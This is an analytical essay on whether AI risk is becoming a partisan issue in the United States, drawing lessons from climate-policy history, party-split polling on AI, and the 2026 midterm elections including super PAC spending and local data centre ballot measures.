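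The costs of climate policy gave opponents something to campaign against. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit little carbon. Industries lobbied for exemptions, and each one the administration granted encouraged more industries to ask. Congress eventually passed a much weaker tax on petrol. Supporting the original tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, though gun control and a new national Republican strategy also contributed.

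Dislike of a policy can make people doubt the problem it is meant to solve. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by giving people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with different proposed remedies. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market policy. Voters could react the same way to an AI treaty if they first heard of AI catastrophe as a reason for new regulation.

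But costs alone do not create a partisan division. In 1997 senators of both parties voted unanimously for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed the kind of treaty that Clinton's negotiators later accepted. Coal workers in Democratic West Virginia had as much to lose as oil workers in Republican Texas. Party leaders affected how voters responded to such costs. In the carbon-pricing experiment by Van Boven and his colleagues, Republicans rated the same policies higher when their own party proposed them.

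### Did mass mobilization contribute?

American environmentalism was a mass movement long before it became partisan. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and later that year the Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0. Large climate protests came much later. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in September 2014, and school strikes spread across the country in 2019. By then the parties' voters had been moving apart for more than 15 years, so these protests could not have started the division, though they could have widened it.

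The critics' argument is stronger if mobilization includes any attempt to win mass support. The Clinton administration's 1997 campaign for a climate treaty raised public attention, and partisan sorting followed almost at once. *An Inconvenient Truth* recruited a new generation of activists, but overall opinion did not change and the parties continued to move apart. In both cases, though, the most visible advocates were leading Democrats. This history therefore supports the concern about becoming tied to one party's politicians more than the concern that protest itself causes sorting.

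Campaigners also did not control when the issue became prominent. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analysed floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that discussion of climate change responded to news stories and outside events. Even if advocates had avoided public campaigning, they would still have faced periods of high attention.

In *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020), Dylan Bugden gave Americans descriptions of climate protests that used different tactics, then measured their support. Peaceful marches and civil disobedience both raised support among Democrats who believed that humans cause climate change. Only peaceful marches raised it among independents. Neither tactic had an effect on Republicans.

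Protest in Bugden's experiment could widen the gap between the parties, but only by winning over Democrats. That is less harmful to an agreement than a Republican backlash, because a Republican leader who defended the agreement would face no more opposition within the party than before. But Bugden's respondents read about a protest only once. In real politics, they would also hear what Republican leaders and television presenters said about it, possibly for months.

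Disruptive protest also seems to do less damage than its critics expect. In a *Nature* article summarised in CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023), Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis conclude that such protest does not appear to reduce concern about climate change or support for climate policy.

A movement's membership may matter more than its tactics. *Reaching Across the Aisle* describes Democrats as the core of the mainstream American climate movement. Legislators pay particular attention to constituents from their own party, so a movement made up mostly of Democrats has little influence on Republicans in Congress. The paper argues that Republican citizens who lobby their representatives could be critical to building conservative support. If so, mass mobilization could reduce the partisan division if it recruited such Republicans.

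### The failure of cap and trade

Advocates of quiet bargaining had their own chance in 2009. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had spent years negotiating a plan for cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Cap and trade also appealed to economists and to some Republicans, including John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later said at a symposium that the coalition had relied on its business members to deliver crucial Republican votes and had neglected its political base, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013).

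The House passed a version of the plan in June 2009. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how it then failed in the Senate. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democratic members of Congress at public meetings, while well-funded advertising pressured senators. Successive attempts at compromise failed. McCain and other Republicans who had once been sympathetic withdrew, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate gave up because no bill could come close to the 60 votes it needed. Mitt Romney had once been open to cap and trade, but by the time he won the Republican nomination in 2012 he was questioning whether humans contributed to global warming.

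Skocpol concludes that insider bargaining could no longer succeed because Republican politicians feared activists in their own party more than they wanted compromise. She bases this partly on a comparison with health care reform, which Congress passed in the same period. Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they built a national coalition to campaign for the bill. She thinks climate advocates needed a similar network of unions, churches and community groups, and a law whose benefits ordinary families could see. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she suggested that the government return most carbon tax revenue to citizens as annual payments. At a Harvard event, she had heard a supporter of higher carbon prices call a $25 rise in monthly electricity bills small, and she thought most families would disagree.

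Her critics offered other explanations. Many environmentalists blamed the recession, or said that Obama should have put climate ahead of health care. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress argued that 51 senators would have voted for the bill and that Obama could have pushed Congress to pass it under a procedure that required only a simple majority. Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups behind the plan, suggested that the strategy had been sound but badly carried out. Skocpol answered that the strategy had been bad and reformers needed a new one.

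Skocpol's reply to Romm is strong, but her comparison with health care cannot settle the argument because the two bills differed in many ways besides the size of the coalition behind them. For example, many Democrats came from states that depended on coal or oil, which health reform did not threaten.

The episode is awkward for both sides of the debate about AI. Climate advocates bargained privately with companies, but the issue still became more partisan, partly because their opponents built a mass movement. That counts against relying on quiet advocacy alone. However, Skocpol wanted a centre-left coalition that would help Democrats hold the Senate and weaken the 60-vote rule. Such a coalition can pass a domestic law without Republican votes, as health reformers did, but it would not be enough for a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

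### How much has the division slowed climate action?

Some participants in the debate about AI safety reject the climate analogy because they think polarization has done less harm than the analogy implies. They argue that climate policy is less partisan in many other countries and that technical and practical obstacles have mattered more. American emissions partly support this view. The 2009 bill aimed to bring emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Congress never passed it, yet the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that net American emissions in 2022 were 17% below the 2005 level. Power companies had replaced much of their coal with cheap natural gas, and wind and solar power had become much cheaper.

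Heninger argues that partisanship brought environmentalists flat or falling public support, fewer major laws, and executive policies that changed with the president. The 2009 climate bill would have required much deeper emissions cuts after 2020, reaching 42% by 2030. The Inflation Reduction Act weakens his point about major laws, because Democrats passed it in 2022 without a single Republican vote. But a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of its subsidies in 2025, which supports his point about instability.

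Emissions fell without a lasting political agreement because cleaner energy became cheap enough for companies to choose it. Market incentives would help limit dangerous AI in the same way only if safer systems were cheaper or more useful than dangerous ones. Otherwise, companies will have a reason to keep building the dangerous ones, and a country too divided to restrain them by law will not be able to rely on the market instead.

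## How far do Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI risk?

AI has not yet divided American voters by party as climate change did, but Republicans and Democrats have begun to diverge on some questions. The gap between them is only a few points on general questions about AI, mostly 10 to 25 points on questions about regulation, and more than 60 points on President Trump's handling of AI. Pollsters word their questions differently and interview different groups, so a larger gap in a later survey does not by itself mean the parties have moved apart.

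### General concern

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were more worried at first. In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party.

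This convergence doesn't show in the national share of adults more concerned than excited about AI, which was 52% in 2023, 50% in June 2025 and 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest figure. Comparisons with 2021 are less reliable because Pew worded the question differently that year, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and giving examples such as recognizing speech. Only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, and part of the later rise may come from the change in wording.

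Other surveys also found small differences. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, in which 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. That gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points by a rough calculation from the number of people interviewed in each party.

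In a national poll in April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. This is the poll question closest to AI catastrophe. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in each party, called it extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A campaign about loss of control would therefore start with majorities of both parties sharing its basic concern, though people can agree with a poll question without feeling strongly about it.

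Republicans and Democrats differ more about particular harms. In its summer survey, Annenberg asked how AI would affect each of several areas over the next ten years.

| Area | Democrats expecting a negative impact | Republicans expecting a negative impact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
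| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |

The partisan gap is widest on the environment, which divided the parties long before AI did. If environmental causes came to dominate an AI safety movement, as Leicht fears, support for it would split along the same party lines. Children's safety and privacy carry less of this risk, and more people in both parties worry about them than about the environment.

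### The pace of development

Republicans and Democrats agree less about the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. An earlier Fox News poll, from January 2026, found a similar difference: 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so.

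One possible reason is that politicians now argue about how fast AI should develop. Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Republicans can feel uneasy about AI without disagreeing with him, but saying it is developing too fast comes close to disagreement. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll, however, gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, which could lead them to prefer speed whatever the president said.

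### Regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but the Democratic majorities are larger. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found this in a telephone poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, which the University of Georgia conducted between 7 and 15 October. The national surveys from Annenberg and the University of Massachusetts used different questions but found a similar pattern.

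| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |

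In Annenberg's summer survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI. The main difference between the parties was that 31% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of the Trump administration rather than a view about AI rules.

Some accounts of these polls make the parties sound closer than they are. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes the gap on regulation as "almost nothing", but 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the survey it discusses said the government had done too little. Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after accounting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology and party overlap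 heavily in the United States. The result suggests that party loyalty explains little beyond what ideology already explains, but a party leader would still face the 12-point gap.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more sharply about international cooperation. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

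Neither question mentioned a treaty or a catastrophe, and the answers to both may reflect older attitudes toward foreign cooperation. Even so, the Fox result suggests that people who support regulation won't necessarily support an international agreement. A Republican president could tell the party's voters that an AI treaty was regulation, which most of them want, but opponents could attack it as a limit on American independence.

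Data centres provide a rough test of whether public attention to an AI issue divides the parties. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, a change in respondents cannot explain much of the increase. The gap between the parties did not grow, even though data centres were one of the most contested AI issues of the year.

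Surveys from later in 2026 found larger gaps. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. In the October poll of Georgia voters, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres for AI. These surveys differ too much from Annenberg's to show that the parties moved apart over the summer, but they are a reason not to assume that the shared rise in opposition will last.

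### AI companies and the president

The clearest signs of sorting are in views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2024 the difference was 1 point. Axios reports that the gaps for Nvidia and Meta also widened.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had a gap of only 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both companies make chatbots, so opinions about the technology alone cannot easily explain why the parties disagreed about OpenAI but not Anthropic. Voters may have noticed which companies were close to the president. Familiarity could also matter, since far more Americans use OpenAI's ChatGPT than Anthropic's Claude and may have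 firmer views about OpenAI.

Pew found a similar change when it asked how much confidence people had in the government and in companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with one from August 2024. The table shows the percentage of respondents with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
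|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans had been 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, but within two years they were 13 points less likely. The gap between the parties on confidence in companies grew from 1 point to 12. The national figure for companies stayed at 59%, so it doesn't show this change.

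Republicans and Democrats disagree much more when they judge Trump himself. In *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 86% of Democrats and only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The survey does not name its pollster, so its exact figures deserve caution, but Annenberg's spring survey found a similar pattern. It asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better. The parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap on any of those issues, compared with 75 on immigration. That 65-point gap was still nearly three times the gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little.

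### Why did the parties trade places?

The simplest explanation is that each party's voters took cues from the president. Joe Biden's administration was writing rules for AI in 2023 and 2024, and Trump then embraced the industry.

The question about government is weak evidence for this. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so Republicans might have gained confidence even if Trump had never mentioned AI. The question about companies is more useful because the election did not change who runs them, although voters may have been reacting to what the companies did.

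Democrats' views of the government also shifted more than Republicans' did, by 20 points compared with 9. This fits Merkley and Stecula's finding that voters seemed to react against the other party's leaders on climate change. Views of companies shifted by about the same amount in both parties.

Age could explain part of the Democratic shift, because younger voters lean toward the Democrats. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern is rising among young adults. Pew found in February 2026 that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But young adults' concern cannot explain why Republican concern fell.

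Republican concern on Pew's main question fell at some point between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, so the decline may have begun before Trump returned to office. The published totals also don't show how many voters changed their party rather than their opinion of AI.

If leaders did cause much of the change, the parties' positions could change again. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden, so a Republican president who supported limits on AI might win many of them over. But the reversal also means that a president can divide voters over AI without a mass campaign.

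### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Voters have no settled view of which party would handle AI better. In March 2026, The Washington Times reported that the 1,000 registered voters in an NBC News survey did not trust either party on the issue. In April, Fox News found Democrats ahead on AI, 51% to 46%, among 1,001 registered voters, a lead within the margin of error.

Polls from September differed on which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. At the end of the month, registered voters in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%.

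The answer options explain some of this variation. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, about 4 in 10 did, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more on AI. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which pushed more of them toward a party. Even so, 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues in the poll. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was close to their 12-point lead in the race for the House, so it may partly reflect the party's general advantage that month.

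AI still seems to matter less to voters than older issues. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Quinnipiac found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, but this measures their opinion rather than how much the issue mattered to them. Exit polls are a better guide to what decided their choice because they question people who have just voted.

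Matthew Levendusky, who wrote *The Partisan Sort*, said of Annenberg's spring survey that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do", according to ScienceBlog. He thinks either party could gain by persuading voters that it has the right approach to AI. Lenz's research suggests instead that voters would learn their party's position on AI and adopt it, and that few would change their vote. The broad agreement about AI risk would then last only until party leaders took clear, opposing positions.

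## Did the 2026 midterm elections turn AI into a party issue?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 made AI a party issue among politicians, but much less so among voters. Democrats campaigned against technology companies, gained more than 40 seats in the House and won control of both chambers. However, voters ranked other issues well above AI, and many Republicans joined Democrats in opposing the data centres that train and run AI models.

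### Party leaders before the vote

Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that worries about AI in November 2025 were still "without an anchor in one party". By September 2026, President Trump had made clear that he wanted companies to build faster with fewer rules, and he dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces", as Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium and said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. But he asked for a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies.

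Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee.

A few Republicans departed from Trump's position. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that AI development must slow down.

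Democrats had partly formed their position in reaction to Trump's. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes an early example: congressional Democrats called for a halt to AI use by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, while supporting lawful uses of AI in government. The approaching election then gave them a reason not to cooperate. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats signalled that they would oppose a federal AI bill because they did not want to give Republicans a win. Leicht thought the bill would have begun to build the federal institutions that AI policy needs. The Secret Congress hypothesis predicts this kind of refusal, though House Republican leaders reportedly had doubts about the bill too.

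### Money from the AI industry

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First wants binding rules for the most advanced systems. According to Kate Gage's guide to the groups involved, *The AI factions* (2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs.

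Each network had one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and each committee tailored its advertisements to its party. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that used Trump's praise for a Utah Republican and another that commended an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that technology groups in the state's Democratic primaries promised to fight Trump and seldom mentioned their own industries. Voters are unlikely to have learned a party position on AI from these advertisements.

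NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives each network's spending and record.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These totals are higher than the $72.3 million that Gage reports from federal filings for all AI-focused super PACs. Public First supplied its own figure, and federal filings leave out spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

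Most of the money went into primaries, where candidates of the same party compete. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. They spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, with Public First's network backing him and Leading the Future's opposing him. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, sought a Democratic nomination for the House. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting.

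Leading the Future tried to stay on good terms with both parties, but the White House objected. After the network hired a Democratic operative alongside a Republican one, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Among the network's donors, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it.

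### Public First's candidates in both parties

Public First is the closest thing to a test of whether safety advocates can build support in both parties at once. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it in 2025 (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The group assumed that some Republican candidates would share their voters' suspicion of large technology companies and act on it in Congress.

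Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. The winners included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, the architects of two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Gage lists four Republicans who lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and one who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

The Democratic wave can explain most of this pattern, even though it looks like a verdict on bipartisanship. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, backed a Republican in each, and lost all three. Republicans in close races therefore lost whichever side of the AI dispute funded them.

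Florida's 25th district is the most informative case because the AI groups' usual party alliances were reversed. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries, while Public First's Republican committee spent nearly $857,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. If AI policy had outweighed party, Singer should have had an advantage, but Moskowitz won. This is weak evidence because it is only one race, and voters may not have known either candidate's position on AI.

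The losses still matter for an international agreement, whatever caused them. Public First wanted more Republicans in Congress who would argue for safety rules within their own party, but it gained few. Rogers, who had endorsed a slowdown in September, also lost.

### The Democratic campaign against technology companies

The super PACs avoided the subject of AI, but Democratic candidates attacked technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) searched broadcast transcripts and online advertising libraries for political advertisements from July to October. It found such attacks in 136 races for Congress or governor, by Democratic campaigns in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28. By the group's count, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024.

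The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the theme, so it had a reason to find a large number. It also searched for a wide range of terms, including "surveillance", "kids online", "data center" and "big tech", so the total is a poor measure of how often candidates talked about AI and an even worse measure of how often they talked about AI catastrophe. The most common advertisements blamed technology companies for the cost of living or for corruption in Washington.

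Candidates used data centres to combine the two complaints. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Gina Hinojosa, running for governor of Texas, promised to stop data centre construction. All three defeated Republican incumbents in states that Trump had carried.

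### Did AI decide any races?

In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News also reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two results may not be independent, since news organisations often share voter polls. Several outlets used one by the research firm SSRS, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

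AI looks much less important in other poll questions. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked AI and data centres tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

Both sets of results can be right, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The exit poll therefore did not show that 56% of voters would have chosen differently without AI. Some people who had already decided to vote against Trump's party may have listed AI as one more reason. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, people who called AI a major factor were more likely to have voted Democratic, but their views on AI could have influenced their vote or the reverse.

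The state results also raise doubts about how much the campaign changed voters' priorities. Data centres dominated much of the Ohio Senate race, yet 55% of voters there called AI and data centres crucial or major, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. If the campaign had made data centres much more important to voters, Ohio's share should have been well above the others.

Democrats had stronger advantages than the issue of AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In 2026 a war with Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed petrol above $4 a gallon, and Trump lost the public's trust on the economy. Adevărul's *Război, corupție și exces de zel* summarises a New York Times reconstruction, based on more than 70 interviews, that lists these among the main causes of the Republican defeat.

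AI could still have decided a close race. Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Because each switched vote changes the margin by two, about 2.5% of voters moving from Husted to Brown would account for that lead. Fewer than 1% of voters put AI first, too few on their own, but people who were angry about electricity bills and blamed data centres could have made up the rest. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

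That vote would have been partly about the cost of living. Lori Lodes of the climate group Climate Power said data centres had "defined affordability" for voters. It is hard to say how much of the issue would remain if electricity were cheap.

Opposing data centres more strongly did not clearly help a candidate either. The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, reports that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data centre bans did better than those who did. The comparison comes from Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, and it does not account for any differences between the states where the two groups ran.

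### The votes on data centres

Local ballots gave a clearer result because people voted directly on data centres. On 3 November, voters in 10 states considered 41 measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Other published totals are higher, partly because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) uses a whole-year count of at least 50 measures by the election reference site Ballotpedia. Of the 47 decided, 46 had gone in favour of limits. Totals also differ because some sources count communities and others count questions. In Ohio, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 18 places, while Fox 2 Detroit counts 21 restrictions. The city of Wilmington voted on four zoning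 changes, which would explain the difference if the other 17 communities had one question each.

Many of the measures applied only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. Headlines made them sound more drastic, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes voters as banning construction or halting every planned facility.

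The margins show that the opposition came from both parties. Trenton, Ohio, approved its limit with 80% of the vote, and several other Ohio towns had similar results. In a town divided equally between Republicans and Democrats, an 80% vote would need support from at least 60% of the Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. These towns were not typical of the country, since many held votes because residents were already fighting a project. But most Republicans nationally also opposed a new data centre in their area, according to the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and they still voted for Republican candidates.

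### Data centres and AI catastrophe

Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about loss of control over AI. In Ohio they talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI in general.

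Opposition to data centres overlaps with concern about AI's harms. In the CBS exit poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks opposition to data centres reflects a wider fear of losing jobs to AI. But the poll did not ask about catastrophe, and respondents could have taken "harm" to mean unemployment or misinformation.

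Opposition to data centers and concern about dangerous AI also call for different policies. A town that caps electrical demand may just send the project to another town or country. Only three of more than 300 local bans across the United States had delayed developments, and those developments had a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. An agreement on dangerous AI would have to limit what companies build wherever they build it, and someone who voted against a noisy data center nearby has not necessarily endorsed that.

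Some politicians did mention catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, said that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction. But he used the warning to attack rich men, which is closer to the usual Democratic message than to arguing for a treaty. Leicht had predicted that more popular causes would absorb AI safety, and the campaign largely supports his prediction.

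It is harder to blame a mass movement for this. The president's support for the industry, rising electricity bills and the calculations of Democratic strategists are enough to explain why candidates took up the issue. Safety advocates helped elect Democrats, but mainly through large donations and advertisements rather than by mobilising the public.

### Position issue or valence issue?

One reading of the election is that AI is becoming an issue that divides the parties, with Democrats on the popular side. Many Democrats now want that. Casar, who leads the House progressive caucus, said after the vote that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, and Sanders called for a national ban on data centres.

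Party strategists are planning for 2028 on the same assumption. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, announced a $1.1 million project on how to talk to voters about AI. The group's co-founder, Rob Flaherty, said that voters had not known whom to trust at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. A party with such a lead has little reason to share credit for a law, because a bipartisan vote would end its advantage.

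On the other reading, AI is a valence issue, because voters of both parties want the technology kept safe and electricity kept affordable, and Republicans will move toward them to avoid losing elections. Some had started before the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. Florida's current governor, Ron DeSantis, who may run for president again, has also distanced himself from Trump on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said that her party's message on AI, including the need to beat China, had put voters off.

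Abbott's experience shows why Republicans may be slow to move toward voters. Hinojosa said that Abbott's halt to permits existed "in name only", and Abbott lost. He might have lost by more if he had not changed his mind, but a Republican who expects the same treatment has less reason to move. A Republican member of Congress also has to consider Trump, who can support a rival in the next primary.

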